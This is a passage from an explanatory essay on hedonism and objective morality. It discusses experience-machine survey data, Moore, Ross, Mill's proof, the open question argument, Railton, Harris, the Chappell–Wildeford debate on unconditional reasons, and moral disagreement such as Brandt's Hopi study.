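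Another possibility is that people simply prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students whether they would want to leave if they learned that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he told some students nothing about their real lives. He told others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third group that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

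De Brigard's reversal introduced a new problem, because the status quo now favoured the machine. Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose reality or the machine for good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people recruited online about a Boris who would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked American adults about a machine for themselves, and asked a separate group to suppose that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

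| Version of the case | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, really in prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, really a multimillionaire (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
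| Machine for oneself, clearer wording (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

These results weaken the second and third premises. Refusal is far from universal and depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the scenario. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that status quo bias and a dislike of risk may explain people's reluctance.

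But status quo bias probably explains only part of the effect. Weijers went from Nozick's scenario to Boris in stages, and the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Removing other distractions accounted for 16 of these points, choosing for someone else for 12, and giving the stranger a life already split between reality and the machine for the other 12. De Brigard's groups were also very small, so only three students chose to leave the machine for prison. And a student who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever known, which is a reason to stay even if she has no general preference for the status quo. The 26-point difference between Weijers's last two groups suggests that relationships matter a great deal to people who face this choice.

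None of this shows that hedonism is true because, as Rowland points out, someone can think contact with reality is good in itself and still think that pleasure matters more. Such a person would stay in the machine to avoid prison but might leave it for a pleasant life in Monaco, which fits De Brigard's results well. To test hedonism, we have to find out whether people give reality any weight at all. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of his 81 participants said that Boris should choose the real one.

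Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, object to comparisons of this kind because, if the real life is no less pleasant, even someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true has reason to choose it in case contact with reality also matters. Rowland also gave people no way to answer that the lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. People do not always explain their own choices accurately, but these explanations are what we would expect from people who disagreed with hedonism, not from people who were hedging.

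Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer hedonists a different defence. They suggest that a real life seems better because it does some good for other people, even though the question was only which life is better for Boris. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on others, but people may not be able to do this.

Philosophers are no more willing to enter the machine than other people. Of the 1,642 who answered the PhilPapers question, 77% would not enter and 13% would. The question was "would you enter?", and in PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* the organisers wonder whether they should have asked what is rational instead. Someone may refuse because her husband would miss her, and her refusal would not be evidence against hedonism. Philosophers make this sort of mistake as often as other people. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread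 or ignored part of the story, compared with 39% of other people. The survey is therefore much better evidence that most philosophers reject the machine than that they are right to reject it.

The experiments weaken the experience machine objection, which textbooks once treated as a refutation of hedonism. But hedonists must hold that contact with reality has no value in itself, and the experiments suggest only that most people give it less weight than Nozick thought.

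### Knowledge, beauty and promises

G. E. Moore made a similar argument seventy years before Nozick. He thought a life of intense but illusory pleasures would not be the best life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) traces this judgement to his principle of *organic unities*, which holds that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts would be worth separately.

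For example, suppose two people feel the same delight at a mountain landscape, but one is looking at real mountains and the other is hallucinating. Let the delight be worth 3 on its own, and the mountains be worth 0 if nobody sees them. Moore thought that delight in something beautiful that really exists has a further value as a whole, which we can set at 7. The person looking at the mountains has something worth 10, and the person hallucinating has something worth 3. A hedonist would say the two experiences are equally good. Knowledge contributes in the same way here, since the first person is aware of something real. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) Moore gave knowledge little value on its own, but in *Ethics* (1912) he named it several times as a good that one might add to pleasure.

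Moore used the principle against Henry Sidgwick's argument that pleasure must be the only good because a world without pleasure would contain nothing good. The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the value of an experience is its pleasure multiplied by (1 + the knowledge it involves). An experience without pleasure then has zero value, but raising the knowledge from 0 to 1 doubles the value of a pleasant experience.

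Moore was less successful in arguing that beauty is good even when nobody is aware of it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds without minds, one beautiful and one ugly, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Many of his early readers disagreed, and by 1912 he seems to have given up the claim. The case for beauty is more convincing when someone is there to appreciate it.

Moore still thought the right act is the one that produces the most good. He would have kept Bentham's procedure and added more things to the total. W. D. Ross, who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930, rejected the procedure itself. He thought people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, being just, showing gratitude and doing good. He thought any of these could outweigh another in a particular case, so it could be right to break a promise if enough was at stake.

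Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, quotes Ross's main example. Suppose I could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom I had promised nothing. Ross would "not hesitate" to say my duty is to keep the promise. A utilitarian has to say either choice is fine. She can't appeal to the damage that broken promises do to trust, because Ross has already counted any such damage in making the amounts of good equal. Anyone who agrees with Ross therefore rejects Rightness, the claim that the right act maximises the total, even if they accept Value.

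### Wronging one person to raise the total

Utilitarians face a more serious objection when the act that produces the most good wrongs somebody. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a Nobel Prize-winning theory and has a loving family. She strongly opposes experience machines. After ten psychologists declared her to be of sound mind, she signed a public statement forbidding anyone to put her in one, and she has hung a copy on her front door.

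Her neighbour Allan has become convinced that only pleasure and pain matter. One night he drugs Phoebe, puts her in a machine, and replaces her with an unconscious android that her family will never be able to tell from her. She now has more pleasure and less pain than before, but her family in the machine is fake, and the physical theories she develops there are false. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees it all and wants to break the vat and free her.

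If nobody else is worse off, Allan has increased total happiness minus total suffering. An objective-list theorist can object that Phoebe has lost her family and her understanding of physics, and a desire theorist that she wanted none of this. But Carlsmith's own reaction, which he gives to Wendell, is that Phoebe was entitled to decide whether to enter the machine and Allan overrode her decision. Someone could think that Allan wronged her in this way and still believe that he made her life better.

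Even if the measure also counted violations of people's choices as bad, it could still require some violations. Suppose each kidnapping subtracts 1,000 units. Allan should then leave Phoebe alone, but he should kidnap her if doing so would prevent two other people from being kidnapped. People who believe in rights usually think that Phoebe's right forbids this too, because they see a right as a limit on what anyone may do to her rather than as one more thing to maximize.

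Most philosophers' answers to two problems are hard to reconcile with the view that only total welfare matters. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A PhilPapers survey found that 63% of philosophers would divert the trolley and 13% would not, but only 22% would push the man and 56% would not. In both cases one person dies to save five, so a philosopher who counted only the deaths would give the same answer to each.

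Utilitarians can reply that rules protecting people from such treatment increase happiness in the long run. Moore defended a strict version of this view. He thought people should follow rules such as "do not kill" and "keep promises" even when they have apparently compelling evidence that breaking one would do more good, because they so often misjudge the consequences. Allan could easily have been wrong about whether Phoebe would be happier, and people who had to fear neighbours like him would be anxious. Utilitarians can likewise explain why the Oxford researchers needed their volunteers' consent. If doctors secretly infected people who had refused, those people's fevers would be no worse than the volunteers', but patients who found out might stop trusting doctors.

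This explains well why utilitarians should support strong rules against kidnapping and secret experiments. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it makes the wrongness of Allan's act depend on the risk of error and the effects of similar acts. Carlsmith stipulates that Phoebe is happier and that her family never finds out. Once she is in the machine, a hedonist must also say that freeing her would make the world worse, however horrified she would be to learn where she was.

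Some hedonists reply that intuitions like Wendell's are products of evolution and upbringing, and so are poor evidence about right and wrong. Others accept that Allan acted rightly if the facts are as Carlsmith describes them, and say the case seems monstrous because no real kidnapping is like it. The second reply is consistent, but it requires giving up a judgement that most people are far more confident about than they are about utilitarianism. It is reasonable only if the arguments for maximising happiness are strong enough to outweigh that confidence.

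### What a measure with several components would lose

In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Far fewer favoured hedonism, so most of the realists presumably think pleasure is not the only good. They could still use a measure of good and bad, but it would have several components.

Suppose the value of a life is P + wK, where P is its happiness minus its suffering, K is how much the person understands, and w is the weight of understanding relative to happiness. Suppose also that Phoebe's real life has P = 60 and K = 30, while her life in the machine has P = 80 and K = 0. Her real life is better if w is more than two-thirds and worse if w is less.

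Sidgwick thought this was a reason to prefer hedonism, because nobody who believed in several basic goods could justify a definite scheme for weighing them. Moore replied that philosophers should not look for "unity" and "system" at the expense of truth. If several things are good, a theory that counts only one of them as good is false, even if it is simpler.

Crisp adds that hedonists face the problem too, because they already have two components to weigh, pleasure and pain. Even someone choosing between two desserts has to remember how much she enjoyed each and judge which would be better. Crisp is right that hedonists need judgement too, but each further component needs a weight of its own. Someone who has felt both a pleasure and a pain can compare them by how they felt, but she can't compare the value of understanding physics with the value of a hot bath that way unless understanding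 matters only for how it feels, as hedonists believe and list theorists deny.

If realists adopted a measure with several components, they would also have to give up the simple account on which goodness is just pleasantness. Someone who says that pleasure, knowledge and friendship are all good has to explain what makes them all good. And if Moore was right about organic unities, adding up the separate values of the components isn't enough, because their combination can have a further value of its own.

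A life with more of every component would still normally be better than one with less, whatever the weights. But when the components conflict, people who agree on all the facts can disagree about which life is better. Someone who sets w at a half will think Phoebe is better off in the machine, and someone who sets it at one will think she is worse off. They may agree about everything she feels and understands, and each may believe the other is objectively mistaken, but they could not find out who is right by measuring her life further.

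## Can a fact about happiness settle what we ought to do?

Hedonists don't have to weigh understanding against happiness, but they face a more basic problem. A person can know exactly how much happiness an act would produce and still ask whether she ought to do it.

### From "is" to "ought"

A defender of the Oxford typhoid trial might argue as follows:

1. The trial reduced total suffering.
2. Therefore, the doctors ought to have run it.

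The conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who thinks that doctors must never make healthy people ill can accept the first statement and reject the second without contradicting himself. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that doctors ought to run any trial that reduces total suffering. But this premise is itself a claim about what doctors ought to do, and the critic denies it.

In Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that every moralist he had read began with statements about what "is", concerning God or human affairs, and then suddenly moved to statements about what "ought" to be. Hume thought they should have explained how anyone could deduce an "ought" from statements that were "entirely different from it".

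The gap is real, but it doesn't show that moral claims are subjective. "Tom is an unmarried man" entails "Tom is a bachelor" because of what "bachelor" means, even though the word appears only in the conclusion. If "good" or "ought" could be defined in terms of happiness, a statement about happiness could entail a moral conclusion in the same way. If they can't, a hedonist can still try to defend the missing premise on other grounds.

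Hume did argue for a more sceptical conclusion. He said that anyone who examines a wilful murder from every side will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. The observer finds the vice only when he notices a feeling of disapproval in himself. A hedonist can reply that the victim's suffering is also there to find, and is a fact about the murder rather than the observer. Hume could grant this and ask what makes it wrong to cause suffering, which leaves the gap between fact and obligation in place. He also thought that moral judgements move people to act, while reasoning alone never does. If he was right, even a perfect measurement of suffering would not move a person to act unless she already cared about suffering.

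### Mill's proof

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, tried to support the missing premise. He admitted that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way, which is to show that it leads to something else that people already accept as good. But Mill thought there was a "larger meaning of the word proof", covering any considerations that could lead a rational person to agree. His own considerations were these:

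1. The only evidence that a thing is visible is that people see it. Likewise, the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons".
4. People desire nothing except happiness, its parts and the means to it.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

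The standard objection to the first step comes from Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", just as "detestable" describes what people ought to detest. People have bad desires as well as good ones, so the fact that they desire happiness proves that they can desire it, but not that it is worth desiring.

Moore took Mill to be saying that "good" means "desired". But Mill wrote about evidence, not meaning, so his words allow a more charitable reading. Seeing something is evidence that it is there, even though people sometimes see things that are not. Similarly, the fact that everyone wants happiness may be evidence, though not proof, that happiness is worth wanting. But this evidence counts only if people's desires are a fairly reliable guide to what is worth desiring. That is another moral premise, and people's desire for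 revenge gives some reason to doubt it.

The third step has a separate problem. Every runner in a race may want to win, but it doesn't follow that anyone wants every runner to win. Mill may have meant only that if each person's happiness is good, the sum of everyone's happiness is good too. But if Bob's happiness is a good only *to Bob*, Ann still needs a reason to promote it.

Mill knew that the fourth step would seem false, since people want virtue, money and fame for their own sake. He answered that these things can become parts of a person's happiness. A miser first wants money for what it buys, then comes to love it for itself, and is happy merely to possess it. Moore called this absurd, because Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is neither. He also distinguished the cause of a desire from its object. The thought of a glass of port may please a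 man, and this pleasure may help to make him want the port, but the object of his desire is the port itself. Pleasure could therefore help cause every desire without being the only thing that anyone desires. Most of Rowland's participants preferred a real life to an equally happy one in a machine, so they seem to have wanted something other than pleasure.

### Moore's open question

Moore thought that Mill had made the common mistake of treating goodness as the same thing as some other property that good things have, which Moore called the "naturalistic fallacy". His *open question argument* is supposed to expose this mistake. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" But people understand the first question and disagree about the answer, for instance when the pleasure is a torturer's, so the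 two words don't mean the same thing.

Moore applied the same test to more complicated definitions, such as "a good thing is one that we desire to desire." Given such a thing, we can still meaningfully ask a new question: is it good that we desire to desire it?

He added that hedonists should not even want to define "good". Suppose one philosopher defines it as "pleasant" and another as "desired". Each is only reporting how he uses a word, so they are not disagreeing about what is good. If the first then urges people to pursue pleasure because it is good, his only reason is that people use that word for it, and that gives no one a reason to pursue it. A hedonist who wants to say something important about pleasure needs "good" to mean something other than "pleasant".

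Moore's argument therefore doesn't refute hedonism. Pleasure could be the only good thing even though "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", just as lemons are yellow even though "lemon" doesn't mean "yellow". Moore credited Sidgwick with holding hedonism in this form, as a principle that people must simply see to be true. But a hedonist of this kind has no further argument to offer someone who considers the principle carefully and doesn't see that it's true.

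One objection is that a definition can be correct without being obvious. Children use the word "circle" for years before they learn that a circle is all the points on a flat surface at a given distance from a centre. But once they understand the definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a figure that fits it is really a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that understanding a definition of "good" never settles the question in this way. Even people who become convinced that only pleasure is good still think they have accepted a disputable claim. The encyclopedia adds that philosophers have not come close to agreeing on the argument's merits.

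Non-cognitivists accept Moore's argument but explain it differently. R. M. Hare thought that anyone who sincerely calls something good is committed to pursuing it where possible, and that no description of the natural world carries such a commitment. On this explanation, the question stays open because "good" doesn't describe anything, which would count against Moore's realism as well as the hedonist's.

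### Is goodness something people can feel?

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that a definition of intrinsic goodness can survive Moore's test. By *intrinsic* goodness she means the goodness a thing has because of its own internal properties, apart from anything it causes. She calls her view *analytic hedonism*. It holds that being intrinsically good just means having the felt quality that all pleasant experiences share. She thinks people get the concept from having such experiences, and that without them nobody would know what intrinsic goodness is.

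Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. The scientist has written down the colours, sounds and smells, but two qualities remain that can only be accurately described as "good" and "bad". To call an experience good or bad is both to describe it and to evaluate it. If Rawlette is right, a complete list of facts about experience already contains some values, so there is no gap between facts and values.

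She also explains why Moore's question seems open. "Good" often means good overall, or good for producing something else. The pleasure of a torturer is intrinsically good, in her view, but the disposition to enjoy torture is one of the worst traits a person can have. So "Not everything pleasant is good" makes sense. But she argues that it makes no sense to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. We would suspect that anyone who said this was using "pleasant" for some other feeling.

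This is not enough to support Rawlette's view, because a person who believes in several basic goods will also find it absurd to deny pleasure any goodness at all. Rawlette's distinctive claim is that, by definition, only experience could be intrinsically good. "Knowledge is good in itself" would then be a contradiction, like "Some bachelors are married". More than half of the philosophers who answered the survey question about well-being leaned towards an objective list, and most of them would have to be confused about a word they use every day. It is more likely that they disagree with hedonists about what is good. If Rawlette replies that the meaning of "good" is hidden even from careful speakers, then what sounds absurd to speakers is poor evidence for her definition.

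Other critics deny that pain is bad because of how it feels. Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects moral realism, holds that its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude to the sensation. Rawlette replies that an ordinary pain has at least two components, a bodily sensation such as burning and a feeling of badness. Morphine and some kinds of brain surgery can remove the feeling of badness while leaving the sensation. Rawlette thinks such patients have lost a quality of experience, though Street could say they have merely stopped wanting the sensation to end. Rawlette also points out that newborn babies seem to feel pain though they can't form plans to avoid it, and that people sometimes pull away from a harmful stimulus by reflex without feeling anything bad.

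She also describes the physician Paul Brand, whose leprosy patients had no feeling in their hands and feet. Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned the patients when they were damaging themselves, but the patients ignored the warnings. His team then built a version that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel, and the patients switched it off.

Brand's experience is good evidence that pain moves people in a way that mere information does not, but weaker evidence that pain justifies what it moves them to do. The patients who switched off the device were responding to real pain, and by doing so they risked their fingers. Rawlette can say that the pain was bad but losing a finger would have been worse. But to reach that conclusion, the patients would have had to weigh future suffering against present suffering, and feeling the pain was not enough to do that.

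Rawlette's hardest task is to get from "my pain is bad" to "everyone ought to prevent it". She gives three reasons for this step. First, when she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help ought to. Second, the feeling of badness doesn't refer to a particular person who must act. Third, a person's life is only a chain of connected experiences, so there is no deep fact that could give someone a reason to care about their own future pain but not about a stranger's.

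The first reason rests on how pain seems to one philosopher, and others may find that their own pain seems bad only for them. The second could also support the opposite conclusion, because a feeling that doesn't refer to anyone in particular may not require anything of anyone. The third is the strongest. Someone who accepts that personal identity is so shallow has little ground for treating her own future pain as special. But she could conclude that she has less reason than she thought to care about her own future, rather than more reason to care about everyone else's. Even if she has reason to care about everyone, she may still think that some ways of reducing suffering are wrong. Rawlette can explain why the felt badness of a headache is a fact, but she still has to explain why it obliges a stranger to act, and why adding up such feelings settles what the stranger should do.

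### Two concepts and one property

A naturalist can accept Moore's claims about meaning and still reject his conclusion. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts, and a person can understand both words and still wonder whether water is H2O. Chemists nevertheless discovered that the two terms refer to the same substance. Since the 1970s, naturalists such as Gilbert Harman, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon have argued that goodness could likewise turn out to be a natural property, even if that doesn't follow from the meaning of "good". Our ability to wonder whether something with that property is good would then not show that goodness is a different property.

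The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Derek Parfit's reply to the comparison between goodness and water. The idea of water is the idea of whatever explains the behaviour of the liquid in rivers and lakes, and science found that H2O explains it. Parfit thought that goodness is not "whatever plays a certain role", so science could not similarly discover that goodness is pleasure. Other critics question whether moral words refer to things in the way "water" does. Richard Boyd's theory of reference and the "Moral Twin Earth" thought experiment are central to that dispute.

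Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the most direct answer to Parfit's kind of challenge, because he describes a role that a person's good might play in explaining what happens. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with complete knowledge of his body, circumstances and tastes, and he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead of milk. Roughly, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to seek if he knew everything relevant and reasoned without error.

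This good is objective in the sense that Lonnie and everyone else can be wrong about it. He needs clear fluids because of the state of his body, his tastes and his surroundings, and the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reveal that need. The need also explains why Tad, another traveller with the same illness, recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Tad happens to want clear fluids, so his wants match his good.

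Railton extends the idea to morality. He holds that what is morally best is whatever would be rational for a society that gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Facts about what is morally best are also supposed to explain events, because groups whose interests a society ignores tend to become discontented and press for change, as people without the vote did. Railton grants that this pressure often fails, and that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for centuries.

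If Railton is right, facts about the world can make moral claims true, though they might not be facts about happiness. Sayre-McCord lists several natural properties that philosophers have identified with being valuable, including being pleasant, being preferred, being something people would still prefer with full information, and being something an impartial spectator would approve of. Chemists could find out by experiment what water is, but it is unclear what experiment could show which of these four properties is the right one. Railton's own view is closer to the full-information account than to the one based on pleasure, and in a note to *Naturalism and Prescriptivity* (Railton, 1989) he says that he finds another view more plausible than hedonism. Carlsmith's Phoebe, who refuses the experience machine, might still refuse it with full information. On Railton's account, a real life would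 then be better for her, even if it contained less pleasure.

Railton also acknowledges a limit to his account. Hume described a "sensible knave" who breaks his word whenever it suits him. Railton imagines this man admitting that his attitude is unjust and adding, "But what is that to me?" The knave knows what justice is and sees that it matters to other people, but he has no desire that acting justly would serve. Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to be just, but insists that the moral "ought" still applies to him. Many people think this gives up what they most wanted from objective morality, a fact that would give the knave a reason to be just regardless of his desires.

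Railton discusses a similar complaint in his 1989 paper, that a hedonist who no longer claims that reason commands everyone to pursue the good has changed the subject. He answers on the hedonist's behalf that the idea of such a command may come from philosophers and not from ordinary talk about what is good for people. This reply is fair for terms like "good for you" but less convincing for "wrong", since people who tell a torturer that he is acting wrongly usually think they are giving him a reason to stop.

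The appeal to an informed self raises a difficulty even for people with ordinary desires. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account can hardly achieve all its aims for things that are good for someone in themselves. Lonnie has a clear reason to listen to Lonnie-Plus about milk, because he already wants to feel better. But suppose Lonnie-Plus wants him to take up chess for its own sake, and Lonnie has no interest in it. If Lonnie should listen because Lonnie-Plus can see that chess is good for him, the account presupposes the value it was meant to explain. If Lonnie-Plus simply has different tastes, it is unclear why Lonnie should defer to them.

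*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) contains a "new open question" about action rather than meaning. Suppose we know that we ought to maximise happiness. We can still describe a rival standard, "ought-twin", which differs only in requiring people to keep promises whatever the cost. In a case where we ought to break a promise and ought-twin to keep it, we still have to decide which standard to follow, and learning another fact about either standard doesn't settle that. A realist may answer that knowing what we ought to do is the same thing as having the question settled. The puzzle isn't a special problem for hedonists, because it arises in the same way for Moore's indefinable goodness or any other moral fact.

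### The worst possible misery for everyone

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks readers to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. If the word "bad" applies to anything, he says, it applies to this, and every other possible state of the universe is better. He argues that what moves conscious creatures away from this misery depends on facts about brains and the world, so science can in principle discover right and wrong answers about how to live.

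Almost everybody will agree that this universe would be very bad. Hedonists, Moore and defenders of rights will all agree, since it would contain no friendship, no enjoyment of beauty and no respect for anyone. The agreement therefore can't show that misery is the *only* bad thing. Nor does it show that the badness is stance-independent. A subjectivist will say that the worst misery is bad because everyone who judges it detests it, so she would also expect everyone to agree.

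The example also leaves most comparisons undecided. Suppose two people each have a welfare of −100, the worst possible. In one alternative they have −100 and −40, and in another they have −75 each. Both alternatives are better than the starting point, but Harris's argument doesn't determine which of the two is better. The first has the higher total, −140 against −150, while the second is better for the worse-off person. Real decisions nearly always involve choices like the one between these two alternatives, in which some people gain and others lose.

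Harris's critics mainly object that he chose well-being as his standard and did not discover it. In *Why there is no objective morality* (2013), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne agrees that moral judgements nearly always match what increases well-being, and he favours actions that increase it. But he says that science, unlike morality, needs no "add-ons". Once biologists found that birds descended from dinosaurs, they had nothing further to decide, whereas someone who has worked out all the effects of eating humanely raised animals must still decide whether well-being is the right standard, whose well-being counts, and how to weigh a person's against a chicken's.

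Harris answers part of this well by comparing morality to medicine. Doctors can't define health exactly, and no experiment proves that people should value it, yet nobody thinks the difference between a healthy person and a dying one is a matter of opinion. The comparison shows that a vague standard can still be useful, and that it can yield objective answers once people have adopted it. But it also supports Coyne. A doctor can tell a man that smoking will probably shorten his life, but medicine can't settle whether he ought to stop, because that depends on how much he values a longer life against the pleasure of smoking.

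### Are all reasons conditional?

Coyne's contrast between science and morality depends on the assumption that science needs no standards of its own. Railton had already questioned this in 1986, arguing that evidence can't compel a person to accept a scientific theory unless she also accepts certain standards for choosing between theories. In 2025 the philosopher Richard Chappell and the researcher Peter Wildeford argued over whether objective morality can be defended on the same grounds.

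Wildeford holds that every reason depends on some goal. "You ought to take the train" is true if you want to arrive by noon, and "You ought to fund vaccines" is true if you want less suffering. Because there are objective facts about which acts best serve a given set of values, people can still learn from moral discussion that their values conflict, or that a policy they support defeats its purpose. But there is no fact about which values are correct independent of every standard. Human aversion to suffering is so deep that it *feels* unconditional, and Wildeford thinks this explains moral intuitions without any mysterious facts.

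Chappell replies that some goals are worth having in themselves, just as some beliefs are worth holding. He asks what Wildeford would say about ordinary reasoning from evidence. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But it would be silly to expect emeralds first dug up in 2031 to be blue. Chappell argues that if there is a fact about what is reasonable to believe here, then facts about what is reasonable to want are no stranger.

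Wildeford's first answer is that belief has a built-in goal of representing the world accurately, while ethics has no such goal. But in Chappell's example, the person who expects green emeralds and the person who expects grue ones both want to be accurate, so the goal of accuracy can't explain why only one of them is reasonable. Whether their predictions come true can't explain it either, because even if the emeralds of 2031 did turn out to be blue, it would still have been unreasonable in 2025 to expect this.

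Wildeford then accepts that "reasonable" also depends on a standard, and says that the standards of good reasoning are so widely shared that people forget they are there. This is consistent, but it means he can no longer say that someone who reasons in grue-like ways is simply mistaken, only that she fails to meet a standard that nearly everyone else accepts. His view about pain has a similar problem. Imagine a man who knows that a drink will cause him a week of agony next month and who, though vividly aware of all the facts, doesn't care. If reasons depend only on his present goals, he has no reason to refuse the drink. Wildeford could say that the man will care next month, but he would need to explain why next month's goals give the man a reason today.

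Chappell's view has problems too. Wildeford asks what could make a goal warranted other than a further goal or standard. Chappell admits that when two people's basic standards clash, neither may be able to persuade the other, though he thinks at least one of them is still mistaken. He can fairly add that every position, including Wildeford's, rests on assumptions a determined opponent could reject. The comparison with belief therefore answers one objection to unconditional goals, that they would be unlike anything else people accept, but it doesn't show that any exist. Someone could take the grue example as a reason to be less confident about objective standards of belief rather than more confident about objective standards of value.

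On Wildeford's view, a welfare measure can still be used to give objective advice to everyone who wants less suffering, which is nearly everyone, but it would give Hume's knave no reason to follow that advice. On Chappell's view, the knave may be mistaken about what is worth caring about. But a defender of honour, or of rights that no total of welfare can override, could draw the same comparison between goals and beliefs to defend her own goals, so a hedonist needs a separate argument that happiness is the warranted goal.

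## How much do people really disagree about morality?

Chappell admitted that two people's basic moral standards may clash so badly that neither can persuade the other. How often this happens matters for Independence, the claim that facts about good and bad hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Disagreement alone doesn't refute Independence, and it is a special problem for objectivity only if ignorance and bias can't explain it.

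### Sorting disagreements

Suppose Ann thinks the state may execute murderers and Bob thinks it may not. What their disagreement shows depends on where it comes from. Philosophers distinguish several possibilities:

- *Merely apparent*: the two sides don't contradict each other. People in one society call polygamy acceptable and people in another call it wrong, but each group may be speaking only about marriage under its own conditions.
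- *Factual*: the two sides have different beliefs about something non-moral. Ann thinks executions deter murderers and Bob thinks they don't.
- *Distorted*: self-interest, prejudice or some other bias has affected someone's judgement. Rich men who can afford several wives have a motive to approve of polygamy.
- *Fundamental*: the disagreement doesn't come from differing beliefs about non-moral facts. Ann thinks murderers deserve to die even if executions deter nobody, and Bob thinks that nobody deserves to die.
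- *Radical*: the disagreement would remain even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could reach.

These categories overlap. A fundamental disagreement may come from bias or from not having thought the matter through, in which case it isn't radical.

To find out whether Ann and Bob disagree about facts, we can ask Ann what she would think if executions prevented no murders, and Bob what he would think if each execution prevented five. If either would switch sides, their dispute is at least partly factual. Two utilitarians who measure welfare in the same way can disagree about the death penalty only for factual reasons, since both want whichever policy produces more welfare.

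Two societies that disagree about polygamy may share a principle without noticing it. Suppose people in both think that marriage customs should leave nobody without support. This principle may favour polygamy where war has killed most of the young men, and monogamy elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the error theorist J. L. Mackie recognised this possibility but played down its importance.

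Moral realists expect people to make moral mistakes when they are misinformed, have something to gain or haven't thought carefully, because people in that position make mistakes about other things too. Radical disagreement is harder for realists to explain, because they must say why someone with none of these handicaps still misses the truth. Derek Parfit, himself a realist, agreed that such disagreements would be the most troubling. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, calls realists "convergentists" if they concede this point but deny that anyone has found such a disagreement. Other arguments from disagreement don't require it to be radical. Mackie argued from the best explanation of why moral codes vary, and any dispute that capable people have not yet settled can raise doubts about moral knowledge.

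Convergentists can point to several handicaps besides ignorance of the facts. Self-interest may distort moral thinking more than scientific thinking, because people dislike conclusions that make their own conduct wrong. David Brink stresses that few people have tried to make their moral beliefs systematic. Parfit added that secular moral philosophy is young, and that religion may have held it back as it once held back science. These suggestions are reasonable, but someone who can always name another handicap never has to admit that a disagreement is radical, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

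### Birds and insults

Richard Brandt was one of the first philosophers to look for such a case. He studied the moral views of the Hopi people of Arizona and published his findings in 1954. In his best-known example, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and the adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic moral attitudes.

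If Brandt was right, the disagreement was fundamental. But an interviewer can easily miss a belief that nobody thinks to state, and Michele Moody-Adams has criticised Brandt's study. The disagreement also may not have been radical. White Americans who disapproved of the children's game may have eaten chickens that had suffered more than the birds in the game. Both groups might have changed their minds if they had thought harder about what animals feel and why it matters.

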